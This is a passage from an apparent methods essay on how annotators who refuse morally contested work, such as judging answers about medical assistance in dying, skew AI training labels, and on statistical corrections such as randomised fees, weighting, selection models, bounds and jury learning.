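A developer can also test whether people who decline would judge differently from those who join, without contacting anyone a second time. It randomly offers each person it invites either an ordinary fee or a higher one. The two groups are alike at the start, so if participation is unrelated to judgment, their labels should have the same average even if more people join in one group than the other. A difference too large to be chance means that participation is related to judgment.

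Suppose the project invites 1,000 people at each fee. At the ordinary fee, 60 percent take part and 65 percent of them rate the answer acceptable. At the higher fee, 70 percent take part and the acceptance rate is 60 percent. The developer can work out how the additional participants judged:

rate among those added = (0.70 × 60% − 0.60 × 65%) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 30%

People who joined only when offered a higher fee approve of the answer less than half as often as those who joined for the ordinary fee. The calculation assumes that the higher fee deters no one and does not change how anyone judges. Neither is certain. For example, an objector might find a large payment for this work more offensive than a small one.

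Dutz and colleagues used this method in a Statistics Norway survey in spring 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. The agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online, and randomly varied the chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 among those invited online.

| Chance of winning the card | Share of people given that chance | Took part |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 45.7% |
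| 1% or 5% | 45% | about 47.5% |
| 7% or 10% | 15% | about 51.7% |

Among participants offered no incentive, 7.5 percent said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4 percent of those offered the best chances of winning. Dutz and colleagues estimated that 32.3 percent of the people whom the larger incentive brought in had been furloughed or lost their jobs, compared with 3.4 percent of those who would have taken part for nothing. The 32.3 percent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 12 to 53 percent, but the gap is still clear. The two groups did not differ detectably in age, sex, immigration status or schooling, so comparing their backgrounds would not have revealed the problem.

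The researchers used Norway's administrative records to compare survey participants with the whole population. People who took part without an incentive had earned 18 percent more than the average adult before the lockdown. In the group with the best chances of winning, participants had earned 30 percent more. The incentive raised participation but made the sample less representative. Reminders shifted the mix of participants in the opposite direction. A developer who raises everyone's fee to make up for missing objectors could likewise recruit more people and still increase the error.

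Incentives might change what people say as well as who takes part. They don't seem to have done so in the Norwegian survey, since 98 percent of answers about unemployment benefits matched official records at every level of incentive. Annotators might behave differently, because a well-paid annotator who hopes for more work has a reason to give the answers the client seems to want.

Randomising pay adds little cost, yet few researchers do it. Dutz and colleagues reviewed papers in five leading economics journals and found that about half of the surveys that researchers had run themselves offered an incentive, but only two papers had randomised it. However, the developer would have to invite about 2,300 people at each fee to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 5-point difference in the MAID example.

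The greater weakness for this topic is that a higher fee may not persuade objectors. Suppose it persuades 40 of the 60 accepters who had declined, but no objectors. The pool grows from 600 to 640 people, and its acceptance rate goes from 65 to 65.3 percent. The test detects no selection, although the error is still 15 points. A difference in results between the two fees is therefore good evidence of hidden selection, but finding no difference reveals little about people who refuse on principle.

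Randomising something that objectors care about would be a better test. For example, researchers could tell half of the people they invite that their answers will train the model, and the other half that their answers will only be used to check it. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* applies the general approach to a 2019 survey of American political attitudes. Its estimates showed less polarisation between the parties than ordinary weighting did, with more racial conservatism among Democrats and less support for tax cuts among Republicans. The people who didn't answer that survey may have been less partisan than those who did. Some people who decline annotation work may also hold moderate views and simply not want to spend an afternoon on a bitter subject.

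### Changing the task

Some people refuse only a particular way of doing the work, and the developer can offer them another. An annotator who will not look at pornography may be willing to read a description of an image and judge whether the platform should permit it. The student group described by Stanford HAI suggests automatically blurring graphic images so that workers can recognise harmful content without seeing the worst of it. Both changes should help people who find the material distressing or object to viewing it, but not those who think that helping a platform host pornography is wrong in any form.

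Descriptions and blurring can also change the labels. Whether the writer of a description calls a pose "relaxed" or "provocative" may decide the answer, and blurring can hide a detail that shows whether an image is medical or sexual. The developer should ask people who are comfortable with the originals to label a few hundred posts in both forms, several weeks apart. If they change many more labels between forms than when they see the same form twice, the new version has lost information that matters for the label.

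In clinical work, judgment is easier to separate from participation, because a physician can judge whether a patient's decline is severe without assessing the patient or taking part in what follows. An objector who would never accept a MAID referral may be willing to read an anonymous file and give an opinion on the prognosis.

The form also needs an option for "this should not be done". Without one, an objector who compares two replies about MAID has to pick the less bad reply, which then counts as a preference for it. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent "neither", so the developer has to store these answers separately. The developer can then measure how often people reject the whole choice, and on which subjects, without distorting the comparison between the two replies.

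For the hardest items, a developer could bring practitioners and objectors together in small panels. The mixed juries in the 1984 experiment remembered the evidence slightly better, and a panel might similarly notice a treatment option or legal point that one side overlooked. Each member should label the item privately before and after the discussion, and the developer should keep both labels, because the later ones may reflect group pressure as well as better information.

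### A design with clinical scenarios

Suppose a developer wants to know how the whole profession would apply the legal limits on MAID, and already has the records of clinicians who take part. The developer writes eight versions of a scenario about a 68-year-old woman with advanced lung disease who has refused a rehabilitation programme. The versions vary whether she is likely to live six months or three years, whether her loss of function is moderate or severe, and whether the programme would probably help a little or a lot. Two more scenarios serve as controls, one with a patient who plainly meets the criteria and one with a patient who plainly lacks capacity.

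Every clinician reads all ten in random order and answers the same questions.

| Question | Possible answers | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the programme probably help? | A little, a lot, cannot tell | Checks clinical skill |
| Is her condition incurable, and her decline advanced, under the law and federal guidance? | Yes, no or cannot tell for each | Trains the model on limits |
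| What would you do next? | Assess her, consult palliative care first, refer her, decline | Adds actions missing from the records |
| Should any clinician provide MAID to her? | Yes, not in this case, it should not be done for anyone | Records objection separately |

The sample should come from professional registers, because a hospital that forbids MAID might refuse on behalf of its whole staff. In the nurses' survey, researchers gave up a plan to sample hospitals first for the same reason, and used registers to write to the nurses directly. The developer then follows up a random sample of the clinicians who don't reply.

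If each clinician judges ten scenarios, and one person's answers are as correlated as before, detecting an average gap of 10 points takes about 110 clinicians in each group. Suppose that 75 percent of clinicians who take part in MAID judge one version of the patient's condition incurable, compared with 55 percent of those who don't. If only 5 percent of the profession takes part, the overall rate is 56 percent, and a model trained on the existing records would learn a rate 19 points too high. The developer should report the gap with and without clinicians who got the control scenarios wrong, since unfamiliarity with the law might explain some of it.

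Clinicians' answers to written scenarios may differ from what they would do in practice, because no patient dies and nobody sues over an answer. An objector can take a strict position in a scenario but might be more flexible with a patient they have treated for ten years. Conversely, a clinician who would find a fictional patient eligible might hesitate over a real one. Written scenarios also leave out things that assessors notice in conversation, such as a relative who answers every question.

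The developer can measure part of this difference by turning some real, anonymised files into scenarios and giving them to participating assessors who did not handle those cases. If they approve 85 percent of the scenarios and the original assessors approved 80 percent of the real cases, the format may have added about 5 points. The developer cannot check objectors this way because they have no past decisions to compare. Their answers are better evidence of where they would set the limits than of what they would do.

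### Pay, privacy and complicity

All of these methods involve going back to people who have said no, and a follow-up works best when nearly everyone answers, so the developer has a reason to keep pushing. For someone who cannot pay the rent, a fee large enough to overcome a moral objection is hard to refuse. I would rather accept a less certain estimate than keep raising the offer. A project can contact people no more than twice, pay them for the session even if they skip items, and offer other work at the same rate to anyone who asks. The Stanford students also recommend reassignment to less toxic projects.

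Randomised fees may be unfair, because chance decides who is paid more for the same work. The Norwegian survey's lottery had the same problem in a milder form. A developer can avoid most of the unfairness by topping everyone up to the higher fee after the experiment, without announcing this in advance.

A refusal log is a risk because it links names to moral and religious beliefs. A hospital could use it to learn which of its doctors oppose MAID or, if the hospital forbids MAID, which ones support it. Removing names may not be enough in a small group. Manitoba had only 20 MAID practitioners in 2024, so a specialty and an age could identify one of them. The developer should store names and answers separately, give employers access to neither, record details such as age and specialty in broad categories, and delete the link between names and answers once the follow-up is complete. The developer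 should also never require proof that an objection is sincere, since it only needs to know how the person would judge.

Some objectors will refuse even a carefully designed task because they see any contribution as complicity. A physician might reason that a better model makes MAID run more smoothly, so a label of "not eligible" helps the practice as much as any other. The developer can offer to use such a person's answers only to test the model, which would still show how far it departs from objectors' views without training it on them. Some will decline that too, and the project should leave them alone and report how many declined.

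Medicine has debated whether to accommodate objectors for longer. Wasylenko (2023), in *Harmonizing conscience claims and patient access to assisted death*, argues for accommodating clinicians who object, provided they don't obstruct patients. Acting on conscience protects clinicians' integrity and health, and some patients feel safest with a doctor who shares their moral views. Objections can also be an early sign that a lawful practice is wrong, as they were with forced sterilisation. In Alberta, a coordination service arranges information, assessment and provision of assisted death for anyone who asks, so the province rarely needs to compel an individual clinician. Wasylenko sees no good reason to sacrifice either access or conscience where both can be satisfied.

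Wasylenko also describes the opposing view, that a clinician in a publicly funded system acts for the state and must offer or facilitate any lawful service a patient chooses. This argument is serious when a patient in a remote town has only one doctor, but it is much weaker in annotation, where nobody is waiting for care and another person can label the item. The better arguments against accommodating annotators are practical. Separate versions of a task cost money and produce labels that are harder to compare, and a determined opponent could use the invitation to mark every case ineligible. Control items help with the last problem, and a pilot will show whether the cost is reasonable.

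Employers can accommodate objectors by excusing them from the work or by offering them a different task. Excusing them respects their conscience but leaves their judgments out of the data, so an employer who does this may end up with a more one-sided model than one who doesn't. Offering a different task can respect their conscience while still collecting their judgments. The early-warning argument supports this second approach, because developers can only act on objectors' warnings if they receive them.

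## Adjusting data already collected

A developer who can't collect more judgments can only reweight the existing ones or estimate the missing ones. Both methods use an assumption about the people who declined in place of their labels. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) restates what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions produce stronger but less believable conclusions. The corrections that are easiest to calculate often assume the most.

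### Weighting by objection

A post-stratification weight is a group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. In the MAID example, accepters get a weight of 0.67 (60% / 90%) and objectors get 4 (40% / 10%). Multiplying each label by its annotator's weight gives

weighted rate = (0.90 × 0.67 × 70%) + (0.10 × 4 × 20%) = 42% + 8% = 50%

This is the true rate for the population. To train a model this way, the developer multiplies the penalty for each recorded choice by the weight assigned to the person who made it.

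If the project logged everyone it invited, the developer can instead estimate each person's chance of taking part and weight their judgments by its inverse. Accepters then get a weight of 1.11 (1 / 0.90) and objectors get 6.67 (1 / 0.15). The ratio is still six to one, so the result is the same.

The price is more random error, because a few people now have a great deal of influence. Survey statisticians measure the loss with this formula:

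effective sample = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For 1,000 labels, 900 of them from accepters, the formula gives 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so the weighted data are about as precise as 500 equally weighted labels. The effective sample size of 11 given earlier also counted bias, which this formula ignores. In the pool of 600 annotators, about three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the 60 objectors.

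Capping large weights reduces this loss but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 2, objectors would have only 25 percent of the total weight, and the acceptance rate would be 57.5 percent.

The developer should weight individual labels before combining them. Most three-person panels from this pool contain no objector, so weights cannot change their verdicts. In a panel with one objector, the objector's weight of 4 exceeds the combined weight of the two accepters, at 0.67 each, so the objector always decides. Weighted panels would return "acceptable" about 63 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for unweighted panels and 50 percent in the population.

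The weights also depend on knowing that 40 percent of the population objects. The developer would need a good survey that included the same question about MAID, and that survey may have missed objectors too. If their share in that survey were 30 percent, the weighted rate would be 55 percent.

### When the weights fail

Weighting treats the objectors who took part as typical of those who didn't. Suppose the participants are milder, as in the earlier variation where 40 percent of participating objectors accept the answer but the average for all objectors is still 20 percent. The chat model rows below treat the same percentages as preferences for reply A over reply B, with equal starting odds and β at 0.1.

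| | Participating objectors are typical | Participating objectors are milder |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the pool | 65% | 67% |
| Rate after weighting | 50% | 58% |
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Chat model picks A, unweighted | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Chat model picks A, weighted | 50% | 96% |

Weighting cuts the error in the labels by about half, from 17 points to 8. The final chat model is still nearly as one-sided as before, because RLHF amplifies whatever lead one side still has. Giving the mild objectors more weight wouldn't be a principled fix either, since their labels don't show how the firmer objectors would have judged.

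Many projects don't ask about objection and can weight only on age, sex and region, which may correct almost nothing. Suppose half of the population is over 50, and 50 percent of the older half object to MAID compared with 30 percent of the younger half. Older people would then make up about 44 percent of the pool. Weighting them back up to 50 percent lowers the acceptance rate only from 65 percent to 64.8 percent, even though age and objection are clearly related. The change is small because objectors are underrepresented in both age groups. Both groups are therefore too favourable to MAID, and weighting by age changes only the balance between them.

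Surveys show the same weakness. PoliSciData summarises research in which incentives brought in people with more nationalist opinions than those who would have answered anyway. Reweighting respondents to match the population's background characteristics did not eliminate the difference. *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels* (Dutwin, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center evaluation of nine opt-in panels, where errors for some groups reached 15 points. Dutwin has an interest in the comparison because he runs a competing panel of randomly selected people, but Pew conducted the evaluation.

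*Survey Statistics* (2025), a blog post on polling methods, suggests that better recruitment and data on more characteristics might be an alternative to the randomised experiments described earlier. Dominitz and Manski reply to the general form of this argument that adding characteristics is not guaranteed to help. If two physicians share the same age, specialty, religion and hospital, but one assesses MAID requests and the other refuses, a difference in moral conviction becomes a more likely explanation for the refusal. A direct question about MAID is therefore more useful than several more demographic questions.

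### Copying labels from underrepresented annotators

In 2025 Eckman, Ma and colleagues, in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether weighting can improve a trained model as well as a survey estimate. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It has four steps:

1. Sort annotators into groups and calculate each group's post-stratification weight.
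2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, so that the smallest is about 1.
3. Round each weight to a whole number.
4. Copy each label until it appears that many times in the training data.

In the MAID example, multiplying by 1.5 turns the weights of 0.67 and 4 into 1 and 6. Each accepter's label then appears once and each objector's label appears six times. For every 100 original labels, the new training set has 150, of which 60 come from objectors. The copies contain no new information, so a developer who calculated a margin of error from all 150 would get one that is too small.

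The researchers began with 3,000 English-language tweets that real annotators had marked for offensive language and hate speech. They took 12 of the 15 annotations for each tweet and calculated the share of "yes" answers. They then simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator. Type A's probability of calling a tweet offensive was below that share, and type B's was above it by the same amount, which the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points.

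They made four versions of the training data:

| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often use as a text classifier, on each version. They used 2,000 tweets for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing, and averaged five runs with different random starting points. They measured success by the F1 score, which rates the model's yes-or-no decisions, and by calibration, the gap between the model's average predicted probability and the average share of annotators who said "yes".

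For offensive language, the unbalanced pools worsened calibration, more so when the two types differed more. PAIR corrected almost all of this error. The F1 scores hardly differed between the four versions because many tweets stay on the same side of the yes-or-no threshold even when the probabilities are somewhat wrong. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore have missed the skew.

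The results for hate speech were much less clear. Only 16.7 percent of the original labels were positive, the calibration scores were unstable, and PAIR brought no consistent improvement. PAIR looked more promising on ambiguous tweets, where 40 to 60 percent of the original annotators had said "yes", but only 360 tweets met that condition for hate speech.

A later correction to the paper narrows the offensive language result. Eckman and colleagues had described their calibration measure as the average error on individual tweets, but they had calculated the error in the overall average, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. When they calculated the tweet-by-tweet error, it followed the same pattern as the F1 scores. PAIR therefore fixed the model's overall tendency to call tweets offensive, but there is no clear evidence that it improved predictions for individual tweets.

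The larger limitation in applying this result to missing objectors is that the researchers simulated both types of annotator. They deleted type B labels at random, so the remaining type B annotators could fully represent the missing ones, but real objectors don't leave at random. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from reweighted labels, but it did not test what happens when only the mildest members of a group remain.

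### Raking and multilevel regression

A developer may know the population's totals for age and for objection but not how many older people object. Raking adjusts the weights to match one total at a time. Suppose half of the population is over 50, 40 percent object, and the pool of 600 has this composition:

| | Over 50 | 50 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| Accepters | 180 | 360 |
| Objectors | 30 | 30 |

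Weighting for objection changes the top row to 120 and 240 and the bottom row to 120 and 120. Objectors now make up the intended 40 percent, but people over 50 also make up 40 percent when they should make up half. Weighting for age then raises the objectors' share to 41.7 percent. Weighting for objection again leaves people over 50 at 49.7 percent, and a few more rounds bring both shares as close to their targets as the developer wants.

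Raking can adjust for many characteristics, and the developer needs only the separate totals for each one. It still treats participants as typical of their groups, so, like ordinary weighting, it fails when the objectors who took part are milder than those who refused.

Very small groups are a problem for both methods. If the pool has only three objecting nurse practitioners over 50, and all three reject an answer, weighting would treat the acceptance rate for everyone like them as zero. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) handles this by borrowing information from similar people. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes two steps. A statistical model first predicts the judgment for each combination of characteristics, known as a cell. The developer then averages the predictions according to each cell's share of the population:

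population rate = sum of (cell's population share × predicted rate in that cell)

"Multilevel" means that the model moves the estimate for a cell with few people towards the rate it predicts from similar cells. If none of three nurse practitioners accepted, but the model predicts 20 percent acceptance and gives that prediction the weight of 12 people, the estimate becomes 16 percent instead of zero.

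This makes estimates for small groups more stable, but it can also hide how those groups differ from everyone else. If the model includes age, sex and profession but not objection, it treats an objector's unusual labels as noise and pulls them towards the average. The choice of characteristics therefore matters more than the choice of model, as *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) reports from earlier polling research. MRP also needs the population share of every cell, and no census records how many nurse practitioners over 50 think MAID is wrong, so the developer would have to estimate those shares from another survey.

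Like the weighting methods, MRP assumes what *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) calls ignorable missingness within cells. When nonresponse is nonignorable, as when only the milder objectors take part, MRP gives a precise but biased estimate.

### Modelling the decision to take part

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a method that allows for nonignorable nonresponse. His selection model has one equation for taking part and another for the judgment. Applied to annotation, a simple version would be:

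takes part if a + b × fee + u > 0

says "acceptable" if c + e > 0

Here u is everything other than the fee that makes a person more willing to do the work, and e is everything that makes them more lenient. If u and e rise together, as they would with objection to MAID, participants are more lenient than the population. The model estimates this correlation and uses it to predict how people who did not take part would have judged.

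The fee must change who takes part without changing how anyone judges. Economists call such a variable an instrument. In the earlier example of a randomised fee, 70 percent of people took part at the higher fee, and 60 percent of them accepted the answer. Among those who took part only because of the extra money, 30 percent accepted it. If the 30 percent of people who declined even the higher fee would judge as that group did, the acceptance rate for the whole population would be 51 percent (0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 30%).

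Heckman's standard model assumes instead that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions. Acceptance then keeps falling among people who are even harder to recruit, and the estimate is about 46 percent. Both calculations fit the observed data exactly, so the 5-point difference between them comes entirely from what each assumes about people who turned down both fees.

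A valid instrument for annotation could be a randomly assigned fee, a randomly assigned number of reminders, or the recruiter who happened to handle the invitation. Religion and medical specialty would not work, since they can influence judgments as well as participation. A faith-based hospital's ban on MAID would not work either. It keeps staff out of the records whatever they think, but clinicians who share the hospital's views are more likely to choose to work there.

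Even a randomised instrument can give misleading results if it works differently on people who would give different answers, as *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* explains. In the earlier case, a higher fee persuades more accepters but no objectors, which raises the acceptance rate slightly. In a selection model, that rise would imply that reluctant people are more lenient, so the estimate would increase and move further from the true 50 percent. This is a likely way for the method to fail when people refuse on principle.

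Selection models have a well-documented use in HIV surveys, where people who suspect they are infected may refuse a test. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) examines a 2010 survey in rural South Africa in which 45 percent of nearly 17,000 women agreed to testing. Late in the survey, interviewers began giving some households a food voucher worth 50 rand, whether or not the person took the test. Among women who received one, 58 percent agreed to testing, compared with 42 percent of the others.

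| Method | Estimated share of women with HIV |
|---|---|
| Women who took the test | 27% |
| Filling in the others from background characteristics | 28% |
| Selection model, normal distribution | 35% |
| Selection model, best-fitting alternative | 37% |

Adjusting for age, education, wealth and other characteristics barely changed the estimate, but the selection models raised it by 8 to 10 points. These models used both the voucher and the interviewer's identity as instruments. With only one instrument, the result for women was fairly stable, but the result for men depended on which one was used. The best-fitting model for men gave 21 percent with interviewer identity alone and 33 percent with the voucher alone, and the ranges of uncertainty were wide.

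The vouchers weren't randomised, although recipients looked similar to other people once the researchers adjusted for interview month. The method is also better justified for HIV than for annotation, because a recruiter who explains why the project matters could change how an annotator judges an answer, whereas an interviewer cannot change a blood test result. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, which applied selection models in seven African countries, recommends them as one source of evidence among several, particularly for outcomes that researchers can verify objectively.

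The method mentioned earlier, which uses reluctant participants to estimate how absent ones would answer, needs no instrument. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* applied it to eight questions from the 2024 American National Election Study. The correction lowered the estimated share of people who called religion extremely important from 28 to 21 percent, but it hardly changed the results on the death penalty and the importance of abortion. So a contested subject does not guarantee a large correction. However, the researchers measured reluctance by how much people had liked the interview, and someone can enjoy an interview about the death penalty but be unwilling to help carry it out.

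### Predicting each annotator's label

The methods so far estimate how a population would judge, while others model individual annotators so that the developer can decide afterwards whose judgments to combine. Some of these make only a modest adjustment, such as *PEBS* (2026), which accounts for differences in how annotators use a 0–100 rating scale. It does so because a reward model fitted to all annotators together matches an average rater who may not exist. Others, including several recent personalised reward models that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists, learn separate preferences for individuals or groups.

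Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system of this kind for toxic comments. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five of the 17,280 annotators. The model learns from the text, the annotator's groups (such as gender, race and political affiliation) and the annotator's own past labels to predict how a particular person would rate a new comment.

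The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them women. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition and combines the results. In the MAID example, a jury of seven accepters and five objectors would come close to the population's 60–40 split.

Individual predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives the same answer for everyone. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, which is another reason to doubt that demographic weights can substitute for moral views.

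To see whether juries change decisions, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design one each, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators greatly increased the share of non-white and non-binary jurors. On average, their juries reversed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments where annotators already disagreed more than usual. The choice of jurors therefore affects decisions in practice, though these results don't show that the new decisions were better.

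The jury can also vary by item. A developer could use the same model with a jury of clinicians who have expertise in the disease for questions of skill, and a jury drawn from the whole profession for questions about limits. The system can find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. If replacing one accepter with one objector would reverse it, the item deserves a closer look.

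However, every juror has to come from the dataset. The researchers had to drop an average of 4 percent of the groups that moderators requested because the dataset contained too few people with that combination of traits. If the dataset has no firm objectors, the developer cannot seat any, and a jury with five of the milder objectors would accept the MAID answer at a rate of 57.5 percent, about the same as with ordinary weighting.

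### Bounds

Instead of guessing how decliners would judge, a developer can work out every answer that is still possible. The economist Charles Manski set out this approach in 1989. The population's rate is the average of the participants' known rate and the decliners' unknown one, and the unknown one must lie between 0 and 100 percent. With 60 percent taking part and 65 percent of them approving:

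lowest possible rate = 0.60 × 65% = 39%

highest possible rate = 39% + 40% = 79%

The gap between the two always equals the share of people missing, so recruiting more annotators at the same participation rate would not narrow it.

A range from 39 to 79 percent is too wide to show whether most people accept the answer, but the same calculation can determine the majority view on many other items. With 60 percent participation, an item that more than 83 percent of the pool approves must have majority approval in the population, even if every decliner would reject it. If fewer than 17 percent of the pool approve an item, it can't have majority approval. The answer with the wrong minimum age for MAID, which 2.8 percent of the pool approved, could have at most 41.7 percent approval in the population. The developer can keep the pool's majority decision on these items and focus the remaining effort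 on the others.

These bounds require a defined group of invited people who represent the target population. In an ordinary annotator pool, where perhaps 0.6 percent of the population takes part, the bounds would run from 0.4 to 99.8 percent. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a May 2024 poll in which 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted had responded, so his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent.

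A follow-up sample narrows the range without new assumptions about who responds. In the earlier example, the developer approached 80 random decliners. Fifty responded, and 19 of them found the answer acceptable. The acceptance rate among the 80 is therefore 24 percent if the 30 who refused again would all have rejected the answer, and 61 percent if they would all have accepted it. This puts the population's rate between 48.5 and 63.5 percent, before allowing for random error. The range is less than half as wide as before and still includes the true 50 percent.

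The developer can also add a weak assumption. Suppose evidence from similar projects suggests that decliners approve between 20 and 50 percentage points less often than participants. The population's rate must then be between 45 and 57 percent. Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded-variation assumption. It is easier to defend than weighting's assumption that participants and decliners with the same characteristics judge alike on average. But the developer needs evidence for the 20 and the 50, and Dominitz and Manski warn that past evidence may not apply once circumstances change.

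### Language models as substitutes for objectors

A cheaper option is to ask a language model to imitate the missing people. The developer might describe a 58-year-old physician who thinks medical assistance in dying (MAID) is wrong, ask the model how this person would rate each answer, and add the predicted ratings to the training data.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of using simulated respondents to research showing that a model given people's demographic details could match aggregate results from American political surveys. Later studies it cites found that such models misrepresent variation within groups and change their answers when the options are reordered or relabelled.

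Simulated people tend to be too predictable. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared real Europeans with simulated versions of the same people on 15 questions. Background characteristics explained about 19 percent of the variation in the real answers, but 70 percent in the answers simulated by a Gemini model and 73 percent in those simulated by GPT-5-mini. Applying the survey's weights widened this gap slightly.

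That is a serious problem for simulating objectors, because the developer needs to know how often real objectors depart from the stereotype. In the MAID example, 20 percent of objectors accept the chatbot's answer, but a model told to play an objector might reject it every time. The estimated acceptance rate for the population would then be 42 percent, and a chat model trained on those preferences would choose reply A only 4 percent of the time instead of 50.

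*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies consistently find simulated respondents vary too little and caricature the groups they represent. It also cites 2025 research in which models were better at describing how opinions divide within a group than at acting as its members. So asking a model what share of objectors would accept an answer may work better than asking it to rate the answer as 100 imaginary objectors. Training on real survey responses or interviews also improves simulations, but a developer with enough of this data from objectors would have less need to simulate them. In another study the paper cites, a statistical model that didn't use a language model matched the best simulated respondents.

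Newer models may be better at this, but a developer would still need real objectors to find out. Eckman and colleagues point out in their 2026 course that nobody can validate synthetic data without outside reference data, and that evaluation without humans becomes circular. The circularity is worse here because the language model may have learned from a pool with few objectors. According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), simulated responses involve no sampling or real response process, but they can help to test a questionnaire. A developer could use simulated responses to find confusing questions or to draft objections for real people to correct, without counting them as judgments.

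### Checking a correction

Developers usually test a model on labels they set aside at random from the same dataset. Those labels have the same skew as the training labels, so the test would wrongly favor an uncorrected model. If 65 percent of the held-out labels approve the MAID answer, an uncorrected model that predicts 65 percent appears perfect, while a corrected one that predicts 50 percent appears to be off by 15 points.

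The test set has to include people who originally declined. In the case of the milder objectors, weighting gives an estimate of 58 percent approval in the population. Since 67 percent of participants approve, that estimate implies 44.5 percent of decliners would too, or about 36 people in a random follow-up sample of 80. The true number is about 20, a far larger difference than chance would normally produce, so the developer would learn that the weights had not worked.

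This requires nearly all of the 80 to answer, and the developer must not use the same people to build the correction. The developer should also choose the correction before looking at the results. If the developer tries ten sets of weights and keeps the one that best fits the 80, that set's good score is partly luck.

The PAIR experiment shows why a single measure is not enough. The developer should compare the model's average prediction with the average held-out judgment, separately for accepters and objectors and for each type of item. The developer should then check the errors on individual items, because being too strict about pain relief and too lenient about eligibility can cancel out in an average.

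Developers of chat models have to repeat the test after RLHF, because the finished model may almost always give the same reply even if the reward model is off by only a few points, as after weighting with the milder objectors. Sampling several hundred answers from the finished model and asking the held-out people to compare them would reveal this.

### When to report a range or several views

If every plausible assumption leads to the same decision, the developer can use a single label. For items like the MAID answer, the range of estimates includes 50 percent, and more precise weights won't settle the decision. The developer should then report the range, for example "between 48 and 64 percent of the target population would accept this answer", along with the participation rate and the assumptions used.

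Training still needs a single number, and one cautious choice is the middle of the range, which minimizes the largest possible error. With the original bounds of 39 and 79 percent, the middle is 59 percent, which cannot be more than 20 points wrong. Dominitz and Manski discuss this kind of rule, known as minimax regret, but note that decision theorists have not agreed on the best way to choose under such uncertainty. A developer who cares more about one kind of mistake, such as wrongly permitting a harmful post, could reasonably choose a different point.

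A moderation system has to permit or remove each post. When the missing judgments could reverse that decision, the platform can send the post to human reviewers, including some objectors, or openly decide the question as a matter of policy. A clinical tool has more options. It could report that clinicians are likely to disagree about whether a remaining treatment is reasonable, and show the reasons on each side, instead of giving one verdict on whether the patient's condition is incurable.

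A chat model can include more than one view in the same answer, whereas a model trained to give replies in proportion to people's preferences would give half of users reply A and the other half reply B. A third reply could explain the eligibility rules and whom to call, mention palliative care as an option, and say that some clinicians object to MAID and why. The developer could write this reply without knowing whether objectors are 30 or 40 percent of the population, but both accepters and objectors should rate it against A and B before it enters the training data.

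Presenting several views is appropriate where people disagree about limits or about whether to act at all. It would be misleading where the law settles the question, as it does for the minimum age for MAID, or where hardly anyone holds one of the views. The description of each view should come from people who hold it. If accepters write the objectors' case and other accepters approve it, the answer may look balanced but misstate the objection, so the developer should ask some objectors whether it describes their view accurately.
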